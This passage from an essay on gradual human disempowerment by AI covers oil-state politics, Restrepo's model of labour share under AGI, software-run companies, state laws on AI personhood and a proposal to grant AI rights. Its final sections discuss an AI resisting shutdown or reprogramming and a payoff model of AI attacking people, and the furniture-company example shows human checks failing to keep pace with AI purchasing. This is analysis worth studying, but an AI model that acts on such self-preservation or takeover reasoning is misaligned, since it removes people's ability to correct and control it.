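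The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. Andersen and Ross studied whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether democracies survive. Power in the oil states went to kings, presidents and generals, so the evidence more directly supports a prediction that power will concentrate in a few people than a prediction that AI systems will end up in control. And all these studies measure how democratic a government is rather than how well it looks after people. Part of the theory is that oil governments spend generously to keep their citizens quiet. Someone in such a state may have free health care but no vote that matters, which is close to relative disempowerment.

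### Norway, and people who can't work

Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. Fuel exports made up about 13 percent of its economy in 1995, and Ross saw no sign that oil had damaged democracy there, or in Britain or the United States. His model suggests that oil does less damage to democracy in countries that were already wealthy. He imagined a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income was $800 per person before the discovery, and 0.16 points if its income was $8,000.

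It may also matter whether a country is a democracy before the money arrives. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, describe a line of research according to which resource money strengthens whatever kind of government is already there. In much of the developing world that was a dictatorship, while Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. If this research is right, people who still have working elections when AI revenue arrives would be in a much better position than the subjects of a 1970s oil monarchy. However, Masi and Ricciuti report in *Oil discoveries and democracy* that only some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable.

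Norway is good evidence that explicit control can survive when a state has a large income that depends little on most citizens' work. But Norway still needs nurses, soldiers, teachers and oil engineers, and still taxes them, so it can't show that explicit control would survive if the state needed nobody. Even Kuwait needs people to staff its police. No state has ever been able to do without people entirely, so any prediction about one that could goes well beyond the data.

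Pensioners, children and many disabled people seem to be a more direct counterexample, because states spend large sums on them without needing their work. Children are future workers, so supporting them fits the argument fairly easily. Pensioners used to work, most of them can vote, and the people who now pay for them expect to grow old too. None of this explains why a state would support someone who has been severely disabled from birth and will never work or vote.

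The obvious explanation is that parents, neighbours and voters want the state to provide for this person, and many would want it even if they gained nothing. So the argument as people often state it needs correcting. Being useful may give people power over institutions, but they also use that power to help people who aren't useful.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that this care still depends on people whom the state needs. A mother who campaigns for her disabled son can vote, and she also pays tax and might go on strike. If AI did all the work, she would be in much the same economic position as her son, and so would nearly everyone else who might speak up for them. They would then have to appeal to the concern of whoever ran the state, without any threat to back them up. That might work on human rulers, who have families and consciences. But such concern did not stop Nazi Germany from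 murdering disabled people, partly on the ground that they were a burden on the state.

The argument therefore depends most on the fourth step, that explicit control can't last once institutions no longer need people. If elections, courts and constitutions could keep people in control even then, AI could take over every job without people losing power. The oil studies give moderate support to a weaker claim, that a dictatorship is less likely to become democratic when it can fund itself without its citizens. They give little support to the claim that an established democracy would fail for the same reason, and Norway counts somewhat against it. The example of the president who won't leave office shows how a democracy could fail, but not how likely that is. The fourth step is a serious possibility, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

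### When a remedy moves the problem

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that healthy institutions could do enough to correct a failing one, because institutions can influence each other for the worse as easily as for the better. If the economy stopped paying people, for example, the state could tax AI firms and share out the money. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI firms could do the same to resist rules that slowed their growth, then use the extra growth to resist the next set of rules.

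The tobacco case can also support a more hopeful view. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most advertising, after doctors and campaigners had turned opinion against the companies. The links carried good influence too, though slowly. That correction depended on the state and the public functioning reasonably well when the industry was not. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put pressure on all three at once. Companies want lighter regulation, states want an advantage over their rivals, and some people who have close relationships with AI systems want others to accept those relationships. These are ordinary motives, and no AI system has to coordinate them.

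Redistribution can remedy one failure while making another more likely. Suppose AI has replaced most workers, and the government taxes the AI firms and pays every household a monthly income. This could prevent poverty, and firms would still have a reason to make what people want because people would have money to spend. But the government would no longer depend on households for its revenue, and households would now depend on the government for their income. A minister who dislikes a protest movement could threaten its members' payments, and the protesters would have no taxes to withhold in response. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would have less reason to worry about whether the economy served them and much more reason to worry about whether the state did.

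They see the same difficulty in culture. A government could regulate manipulative AI content to protect people, but this would give officials more power over what citizens read and believe, including about the government. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help against officials who abused that power. But it would also let whoever could sway public opinion sway the state, and AI systems might be very good at that.

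This doesn't make redistribution a mistake, since people with no wages and no payments would have even less power. But the government's leverage depends on the form the payment takes. An income that parliament renews each year gives the government more leverage than one the constitution guarantees. Shares that each household owns outright might give it less still, because a minister would have to seize property instead of stopping a transfer. Even then, households would need courts to recognise their shares and police to enforce the courts' decisions. If AI systems had taken over that work, the households' income would depend on whether people could still control those systems.

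## Whether AI could outcompete people for income and resources

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every job. In this model, wages need not fall, and on average they might be higher than before. But the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would shrink towards zero because the rest of national income would grow much faster.

### Restrepo's model

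Restrepo divides the economy into types of work, such as translation or truck driving, and labels each type with the Greek letter ω (omega). The amount of work of type ω that gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

L(ω) is the number of people doing the work, Q(ω) is the amount of compute running AI systems that do the same work, and α(ω) is the amount of compute needed to match one person. If matching a translator takes 10 units of compute, three translators and 50 units of compute translate as much as eight translators.

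Restrepo makes two main assumptions about the future. The first is that α eventually becomes finite for every type of work, so that enough compute could do any job, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is that total compute grows without limit. For physical jobs, he counts energy along with compute, and he supposes that enough extra compute could make up for the human touch of a nurse or therapist. AI might still not do every job, because some could need so much compute that leaving them to people is cheaper.

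A job's future depends partly on whether it is a bottleneck. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its value would rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and policing. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed, and its value limited, while the rest of the economy grows. Crafts and hospitality may be supplementary, and Restrepo suspects that academic economics is too.

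AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI did all the science and people drove all the trucks. As compute grew, there would be more and more new products to deliver, but the number of drivers would stay the same. An extra driver would become extremely valuable, and eventually it would be worth using some of the compute for driving.

Once AI can drive, no employer would pay a driver more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same driving. Competition between employers stops them from paying much less, so the driver's wage approaches that cost. Supplementary work has the same ceiling, because if potters' wages rose above the cost of automating pottery, somebody would automate it. Compute stays valuable even as it becomes plentiful, because once AI can do all the bottleneck work, output grows in proportion to compute, and each extra unit adds about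 as much as the last.

In the simplest case, there is one type of work and ten people, each of whom produces one unit of output. Matching one person's output takes 10 units of compute. If H is the number of people and α is the compute needed to match each one, the whole workforce is equivalent to αH = 100 units of compute. The labour share is αH/(αH + Q), where Q is the amount of compute doing the same work.

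| Compute (Q) | Output from people | Output from AI | Wage per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 900 | 10 | 90 | 1 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 1% |

The wage is the same in every row, but the income of whoever owns the compute rises from 10 to 990.

In this case, the labour share is also the share of output that would be lost if everyone went on strike. If all ten people stopped working, output would fall by half in the first row and by 1 percent in the last. Before AI could do the bottleneck work, a strike might have reduced output by far more than the strikers' share of income, since a few air traffic controllers can ground every plane. Restrepo says that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." So workers could lose nearly all their bargaining power without any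 cut in pay.

Restrepo cites estimates of computing power that give some idea of how far away this is. They put a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If matching a person took as much computation as a brain performs, the labour share could have been close to 100 percent even with AGI. In the very long run, the world's total might reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, and labour's share would then be too small to measure. But the figure for the world's computers dates from 2023, and companies have added a great deal of computing power since. Nobody knows whether an AI system needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job.

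### Whether workers would be better off

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the way people did before, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy already employs people where they add the most value, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone.

But this argument compares AGI with an economy in which computers do no work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper, point out that work today is already partly automated, and they find it much less certain that workers would benefit from going from there to AGI. They say that wages have historically fallen when machines have taken over the most expert part of a job.

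Restrepo's own model allows for losses of this kind. A surgeon may earn a large premium because surgery is a bottleneck and AI can't do it yet. Once AI can do everything the surgeon can, the premium disappears and the wage falls to the cost of replacing the surgeon with AI. How suddenly this happens depends on what was holding automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate a job gradually, as they can afford to, and total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate the job, firms may replace people as soon as somebody finds a method. Some workers then suddenly lose much of their income, while others, whose jobs AI can't do yet, earn more than ever.

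Thompson and colleagues also question whether employers would keep paying competitive wages. If the shareholders of AI firms gained overwhelming political power, they might be able to pay workers less than their work adds to output. The model excludes this possibility because it assumes that everyone receives what they contribute. The strike example suggests that workers would struggle to resist such underpayment, although an employer who underpaid them could still lose them to a rival.

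### Land, energy and horses

The zone without AI would need land. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument breaks down if the economy needs finite resources besides compute and human skill, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for those resources.

Suppose a tenth of all income in the ten-person economy goes on land, ignoring what the landlords do with the rent. In the first row of the table, workers earn half of all income, so they can rent half the land. In the last row, they can rent 1 percent of it. Their wage still buys just as much of anything compute can produce, but only a fiftieth as much land. If people need more land than that to feed themselves, their wage would be below subsistence even though it is still one unit of output, and their relative disempowerment would have become absolute.

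Restrepo replies that AGI would also increase the supply of land and energy, presumably by making more places habitable and power plants cheaper to build. This is plausible, and it could keep food affordable for a long time. He also argues that if land became scarce, its owners would earn more, so wages and rents together would still rise. He writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But labour is spread far more evenly than land. In the example, total rent rises fiftyfold, which enriches landowners but not tenants.

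In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff writes in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that 25 million horses were at work a century ago, and that fewer than 7 million are left, almost none of them working.

After engines arrived, horses could still pull carts as well as before. Their work was worth what it would have cost to get the same work from an engine, as Restrepo's rule for wages implies, but that was less than the cost of feeding and stabling a horse. So the rule alone doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. That guarantee comes from the zone without AI, and horses had no such zone because people owned the pasture.

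Unlike horses, many people own land or shares, and most adults in democracies can vote for a government that will support them. The comparison with horses is therefore closest for people who own nothing and have no political influence. A large part of the world's population is already in roughly that position.

In scenarios the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024, wages could rise or fall depending on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Automation pushes workers out of some tasks, while new capital makes the remaining tasks more valuable. If enough tasks always remain too complex for AI, wages can rise forever. If AI eventually masters every task, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. Resources in fixed supply can make the fall worse. These scenarios conflict with Restrepo's less than they seem to, because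 workers in his model also lose a wage premium when AI masters their last task. Much of the difference depends on whether we compare wages after AGI with their peak or with wages in a world without computers.

### Comparative advantage

A common reply to the horse comparison is that people can find work even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo used to explain why countries trade. The economics blogger Noah Smith made this argument in 2024.

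Suppose an AI system can do a company's bookkeeping twice as fast as a person, and an hour of its compute would earn $100 in drug research. Replacing an hour of the bookkeeper's time takes half an hour of compute, which could have earned $50 in drug research. At any wage below $50 an hour, the company does better to keep the bookkeeper and use the compute for drug research. As long as compute is scarce, companies won't use AI for every job it does better than people, because the compute earns more in the jobs where AI's advantage is greatest.

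Comparative advantage implies that people will always have something to sell, but they may not be able to live on the price. In the same example, if compute becomes so plentiful that an hour of it is worth only $2, the bookkeeper can't charge more than $1. At $1 an hour, the cost of hiring someone and checking their work could easily exceed what the work is worth, and then there would be no job.

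Restrepo also points out that Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods implies only that at least one country will specialise in what it does relatively best. It is often misread as implying that both will. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and the small one has to trade at the resulting prices. AI is like the large country. People might well specialise in something, but AI would do it too, which would cap what people could earn.

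Comparative advantage is a good reason to doubt that superior machines would automatically leave people with nothing to do, but it does little to address the worry about subsistence, because a wage can be positive and still not cover rent and food. Wages in Restrepo's model avoid this problem only because he assumes that nothing is scarce except compute and human skill.

### Whether compute will grow that much

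In Restrepo's model, the economy grows and labour's share of income vanishes because compute expands without limit. Thompson and colleagues doubt that it will. Quality-adjusted prices of ordinary processors fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. The parallel chips that AI systems use have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms could compensate for a while. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms also have theoretical limits, and without further gains in efficiency, more compute would cost proportionately more.

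Even when AI can do a job, employing a person may be cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already perform, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If that is typical of other work, the transition could be slow enough for people to adapt, and institutions would still need them in the meantime.

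Some jobs may need a human by definition. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, since spectators pay partly to see human struggle. They don't think such jobs would stop growth, because output can keep expanding as long as AI does enough of the economy's tasks. But such jobs could affect labour's share of income. As people get richer, their spending shifts towards things like health care, education and entertainment. If they spent an ever larger part of their income on services they wanted from a person, labour's share might never reach zero. Restrepo's model rules this out by assuming constant returns to scale, which in practice means that spending patterns stay the same as everyone gets richer.

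Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives another reason to expect delay. The weakest step in a production process often limits the whole process. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up greatly only when AI can do the vast majority of the steps. Until then, people who do the remaining ones can be very valuable, so labour could keep a large share of income until quite late and then lose it fairly quickly.

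### When falling wages shrink the economy

In Restrepo's model, compute grows regardless of wages, but in reality somebody has to save the money that pays for machines. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2019) shows that if young workers do the saving, automation can eventually leave everyone poorer.

People in the model live for two periods, working when they are young and living on their savings when they are old. The economy has two products, which the paper calls corn and prayer. Corn stands for goods that machines can make, and producing it takes capital and computer code. Prayer stands for personal services and takes human labour. Highly skilled workers can write code or provide services, while the less skilled can only provide services.

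Code lasts, so programmers compete with code their predecessors wrote. The stock of code in any period is a fraction δ of the previous period's stock, plus the new code written in that period. Some of the simulations set δ at 0.7, with each period lasting 30 to 40 years. If the number of programmers stayed constant, the stock would level off, and 70 percent of the code in use would come from earlier periods. Chess programming is an extreme example, because once a program can beat every human player, nobody needs to pay for another one to do that.

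Suppose an invention makes code last longer, so that δ rises. New code becomes more valuable because its author can also sell the right to use it in future. Programmers' wages rise, more people become programmers, and the workers who stay in services earn more too. The young save more, and the economy booms. But as old code accumulates, demand for new code eventually falls. Programmers move into services and their wages drop. The next generation has less to save, so it buys less capital. If capital shrinks enough, the economy eventually produces less than it did before the invention, despite its better technology.

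In Benzell and colleagues' model, this outcome is less likely if young people save a lot or if code can easily do the work of physical capital. It also depends on parents leaving nothing to their children. Many economic models instead treat a family as one person who lives forever. Such a family would save more whenever capital became scarce and interest rates rose, which would correct the problem. Kotlikoff thinks selfish generations are more realistic and says there is hardly any evidence of widespread concern for the next generation in advanced Western economies. That seems too strong, given how much some parents spend on their children and leave to them.

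*Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (2020) reports a similar result. Automation prevents sustained growth in a model with overlapping generations because it holds down wages, which are the only source of investment. The same technology can sustain growth if the model instead has a single long-lived household. The two results suggest that growth depends at least as much on the assumption about who saves as on the technology.

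Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, distinguishes this mechanism from a shortage of customers, with which it is sometimes confused. In a shortage of customers, firms cut production because most people can't afford what they produce and the rich already have everything they want. In *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell and colleagues, the economy shrinks because it runs short of capital. Giving households money to spend could remedy the first problem, but it would help with the second only if some of the money were invested. Benzell and colleagues find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline, while blunter measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting the supply of labour, can make it worse.

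In the bad outcomes in *Robots Are Us*, there may be less for anyone to own, so the paper is better evidence that automation can make people poor than that AI would gain what they lose. Such a shortage of capital seems unlikely if the owners of AI save most of what they earn, as the patient heirs in Trammell and Patel's essay do. Wages could still be low in that case, but the number of machines would keep growing.

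### What has happened to jobs so far

In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that AI had not displaced workers on a wide scale, with young people as the exception. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than among their peers, a wider gap than before. That figure doesn't measure how many of them lost jobs to AI, because a gap can also open when firms hire fewer beginners without laying anyone off, and something other than AI may have reduced employment in the same occupations.

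It is also uncertain which occupations count as exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the various measures give different results, and that several clerical jobs rank low on current use of AI but high on potential exposure. A study's findings might therefore depend on whether it classifies jobs by what AI could do or by what people already use it for.

If the gap does come from AI, its effects could last. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) studies an economy in which junior jobs prepare people for more productive ones. Automating the junior tasks shifts earnings to later in life, which makes careers that depend on experience less attractive. Fewer people enter them, and eventually there are fewer experienced workers. If the automation saved only a little money, the economy ends up producing less. For example, a law firm might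 save slightly on research by trainees but have too few candidates for partner twenty years later. This would not be a loss if AI could do the partners' work by then, so the result applies to AI that stays limited.

We can learn little from this evidence about the long run in Restrepo's model, which would also produce healthy employment for years before wages fell in one occupation after another. Ordinary technological change that never reached AGI could look the same at this stage. The Stanford data are evidence against the idea that AI has already made most workers redundant, but few economists expected that to happen by 2026.

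The next few years might tell us more. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute, describe three scenarios for the period to 2030:

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Modest | AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. |
| Substantial | GDP rises by 8 percent and employment in cognitive work falls by 4 percent. |
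| Extreme | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. GDP grows by 15 percent a year, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. |

When Korinek and colleagues surveyed US adults, the median answers fitted the substantial scenario. Even the extreme scenario leaves the labour share well above zero, and workers as a group might not earn less. If labour's share fell from 60 to 45 percent, total pay would be unchanged once the economy had grown by a third, which takes about two years at 15 percent a year. That growth would not help the unemployed fifth unless somebody shared the gains with them.

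Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute says that 69 leading economists took part in the study, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Faster AI progress alone would therefore not settle the dispute. An economist who thinks people will still be needed for the important tasks that limit output can accept that AI is improving quickly and still expect workers to receive a high share of income.

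### Who directs the income

A vanishing labour share would mean that workers earn almost none of the economy's income, but it would not determine who decides how that income is used. Suppose pension funds owned all the compute in the last row of the table, and every citizen had an equal stake and an equal vote in the funds. Work would bring in 1 percent of income, but people would still receive and direct all of it. The numbers in that row would be the same if AI systems managed the compute and nobody could change what they did with it.

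Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income out of the gains from AI, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing its returns. Either could solve the income problem. Both assume that governments can tax the compute or take ownership of it, and that the AI systems running on it will carry out the decision. Restrepo's model can't be used to test this assumption, because compute in the model has no aims of its own and its owners receive the income.

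The model's measure of output also hides the problem. Thompson and colleagues point out that its production function combines two steps, from work to goods and from goods to what consumers get out of them, so output consists of things people value. Scott Alexander's two automated firms sell each other steel and mining robots, and if no person wanted either product, the model would count none of this trade. Real national accounts could count some of it, for instance as investment in new robots. An economy could therefore grow very fast in the national accounts while serving people less and less, and Restrepo's equations would not describe it.

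His list of likely bottlenecks also matters more for power than for wages. Alongside energy and food, it includes decision making, policing and national security. In the model, these are jobs like any other, and AI does them once compute is cheap enough. But a police force, unlike a fleet of trucks, can enforce or ignore a claim to property. Low wages might leave people dependent on their property or on government payments. To take those too, AI systems would have to acquire property or authority of their own, or manage what people own so completely that the owners could no longer direct it.

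## How AI systems could come to hold property and authority

People who lost their wages to AI could still own houses, shares and land. AI systems could come to control this property in three ways. Company law might allow a firm that has no owners and is run by software. People might keep the title to their firms but leave the decisions to AI. Or legislators might give AI systems the right to own property. Leaving decisions to AI is the furthest along, because it needs no new law and saves owners money. A firm without owners requires somebody to give up the profits, and most US states that have legislated on AI rights have moved to deny such rights.

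### A company with nobody in it

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights or duties, such as the right to own a house or the duty to repay a debt. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, notes that corporations, ships and municipalities already count as legal persons. An AI system doesn't, so it can't own a house or sue a customer who fails to pay.

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks software could get much the same powers through a limited liability company (LLC), a type of firm whose members set most of its rules in a contract called the operating agreement. His paper *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) argues that such a contract can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm does. Someone forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program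 decides, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. If the program picks a warehouse, the company buys it. The program itself owns nothing, but nobody has the authority to overrule it.

LoPucki (2021), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern has shown how to give an algorithm legal personhood. Other lawyers disagree, arguing that the company statutes of New York and other states don't permit a firm without members. They still accept that software could effectively control an LLC with members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers critics who expect courts to step in. These critics say judges might think the result too far outside legal experience, fear that robots will take over, or hold that law exists to promote human rights. Bayern rejects all three objections, but they are partly predictions about how judges will behave, so they can't be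 settled in advance.

An AI system may be able to control a company even if the company has human members. In a post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) asks what difference it would make to keep one human member who is barred by contract from changing the operating agreement. He also imagines an LLC with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never act. This seems to be his most persuasive point, because it doesn't depend on the disputed reading that the statutes allow a company with no members. A law requiring every firm to have a human member might therefore change very little. Bayern adds that a state usually accepts the internal rules of companies formed elsewhere, so it might be enough for one state to permit these arrangements.

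Other legal forms are less convenient. According to the forum post *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, most if not all US states require a corporation's directors to be legal persons, and some require them to be human. Software that operates without any legal form can expose the people involved to lawsuits. The National Law Review describes a suit over bZx, a protocol that claimed to be a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that runs itself largely through software). The plaintiffs argued that it was an ordinary partnership, which would make each partner liable for all its debts. A registered LLC would generally protect its members from such a claim.

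The main practical obstacle may be that somebody has to create the company and then give up its profits. Few business owners would want to do that, but someone who cared more about a cause than about heirs might, and so might a fraudster who wanted nobody to be held responsible.

### Laws against AI personhood

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US states whose legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Six of them show how much the laws differ:

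| State | Status | What the law or bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's code, without a ban on AI personhood |
| Utah | Enacted 2024 | Stops government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Reportedly signed April 2026 | Excludes AI from legal personhood |
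| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 | Would deny AI personhood |
| Ohio | Under consideration in 2026 | Would deny AI personhood, and legal rights as a spouse, manager or property owner |

The Regulatory Review counts North Dakota's law as a ban, but Liebman explains that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the law. The Regulatory Review also lists Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, but JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that the legislature had passed it by 20 April, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. Oklahoma's bill seems to have stalled, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law about technology in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation.

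These laws alone would probably not stop Bayern's company, because the legal person in his scheme is the company, not the program. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) expressly preserves the standing of companies and other entities that state law recognised before July 2022. The Utah Legislature (2024) banned personhood for AI, land and bodies of water, among other things. The bill's sponsor said, "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." But corporations are still legal persons in Utah, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, which sued in January 2025 to overturn the law, points out that the statute doesn't specifically list corporations. A judge could decide that a memberless company is AI under another name, but could also treat it like any other company. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts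 with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI.

The bans also do not stop a human owner from letting AI run a company. The Ohio bill comes closest to doing so, since it would deny AI legal rights as a manager, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. But a firm might be able to get around this by appointing a human manager who approves whatever the software recommends.

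### Leaving the decisions to AI

Suppose the owner of a furniture company lets an AI system choose suppliers. At first it makes 20 purchases a day, and she checks them all in a little over three hours, at ten minutes each. Then the system starts splitting orders and comparing prices every few minutes, until it makes 2,000 purchases a day. Checking them all would now take about 330 hours a day, or the work of more than 40 people. She still checks 20 a day, which is now 1 percent of the purchases.

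Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose work the principal can't fully check. Suppose five purchases a day are bad for the company, perhaps because the system favours suppliers whose low prices won't last. Over 20 working days that makes 100 bad purchases, and the owner's random checks, which take little work, have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one. But if she would recognise only one in ten bad purchases when she saw it, her chance of noticing any falls to about 10 percent. So the volume of decisions may matter less than whether anyone can still judge them. Speed also matters, because the company may have paid for a bad purchase before she finds it.

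Next, she lets the system hire staff and make investments. It buys machines that suit its suppliers' materials and hires people who can run those machines, and the old purchasing staff leave. She can still switch it off, but nobody at the company knows why it buys what it buys, and production might stop for weeks. She has kept her formal control, but her effective control has shrunk to what she can specify and check. She can still get oak instead of pine by asking for it, but if she wants suppliers who will stand by the company in a shortage, she has to trust the system's judgement of who they are.

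Shareholders have long had this problem with human managers. They pay bonuses to address it, and managers also fear dismissal, lawsuits and a bad reputation. An AI system that owns nothing has no bonus to lose. But the owner can test software more thoroughly than she could test a manager. She can run a thousand invented orders through a copy of it, change one detail at a time, and see whether its choices follow her instructions. She can also have a second AI system review every purchase, though this helps less if both systems make the same mistakes. Delegation therefore need not end in a loss of control, but she has to keep paying for checks that rarely find anything, and competitors who skip them will have lower costs.

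Software can already make contracts on behalf of a person or company, though not in its own name, so an AI agent can buy, sign and spend within the authority somebody gives it. In October 2025, California's governor signed a law that stops developers from escaping a lawsuit by claiming their AI caused the harm autonomously, as Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) reports. Rules like this keep people responsible and give them a reason to supervise their AI systems, but they don't make the systems' work easier to check.

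The law determines what people may delegate, but we need other evidence to know how much they do delegate. Financial trading is an established example of delegation on a large scale, since the algorithms involved in the 2010 Flash Crash traded faster than anyone could have approved each order. But a trading program has a narrow task, and investigators could reconstruct what had happened. We can't infer from that example how many firms would let one system choose their suppliers, staff and investments together, which is the arrangement that gets the furniture company's owner into trouble.

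### Giving AI rights on purpose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. They aim to protect people, and set aside whether AI systems deserve rights for their own sake. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same property and contract rights, in the hope that they would lead to better outcomes in an economy full of AI workers.

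Salib and Goldstein start from an AI system that has goals of its own and can plan. Under present law it belongs to a company, which will want to replace it if another system would serve the company better. The system has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals once somebody has switched it off or reprogrammed it. People therefore have a reason to act first, and so does the system. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with made-up payoffs:

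| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| **People attack** | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off isn't credible, because people would have to give something up to keep it and could later change the law.

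The two sides also could not sign a contract not to fight, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a vaccine design. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned just over 5,000, which is more than it could get by attacking.

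That total depends on how much the two sides value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 3,000, however long they trade. For the total to exceed 5,000, the reward for attacking, the decline has to be less than 0.06 percent per exchange. A decline that small might be realistic if exchanges are very frequent. The model also keeps the reward for attacking fixed while trade makes both sides richer, though there would be more to seize as wealth grew.

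Even with trade, the model has two stable outcomes. If each side expects the other to cooperate, both do best by trading, but if each expects an attack, both attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks in an experiment were more likely to vote for peace. These cases are good evidence that commerce can reduce violence between groups of people, but weaker evidence about AI, because neither side could copy itself or learn to do all the other's work.

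Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal depends on AI having a continuing reason to trade with people. They think comparative advantage could keep providing that reason if AI's scarcest resource were something people don't need, such as specialised chips. An AI system might then pay people to maintain its servers. If energy were the scarcest resource, however, it would have a reason to take the power supply and leave people without any, and the proposal might not protect them.

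### Whether AI owners would outbid people

One objection to granting AI systems rights is that they could use those rights to become powerful enough to win a conflict with people. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to systems too weak to threaten anyone, or to those so strong that they need nothing from people. They think conflict with systems between these extremes is practically certain without rights, so granting rights can at worst delay it. Delay could still be harmful if a system used the time to become unbeatable.

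To prevent that, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They might also have to keep records of how they used computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped a system escape control, even if the violation had done no harm yet. Salib and Goldstein argue that only a system with something to lose can be deterred by such penalties. Letting AI systems own property would also partly solve the furniture company's problem, because an AI manager could then have savings to lose.

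The reply depends heavily on the premise that conflict is otherwise nearly certain. If AI systems mostly fail in the limited ways Barak describes, people could control many of them without granting them rights, and granting them would create a risk for little benefit.

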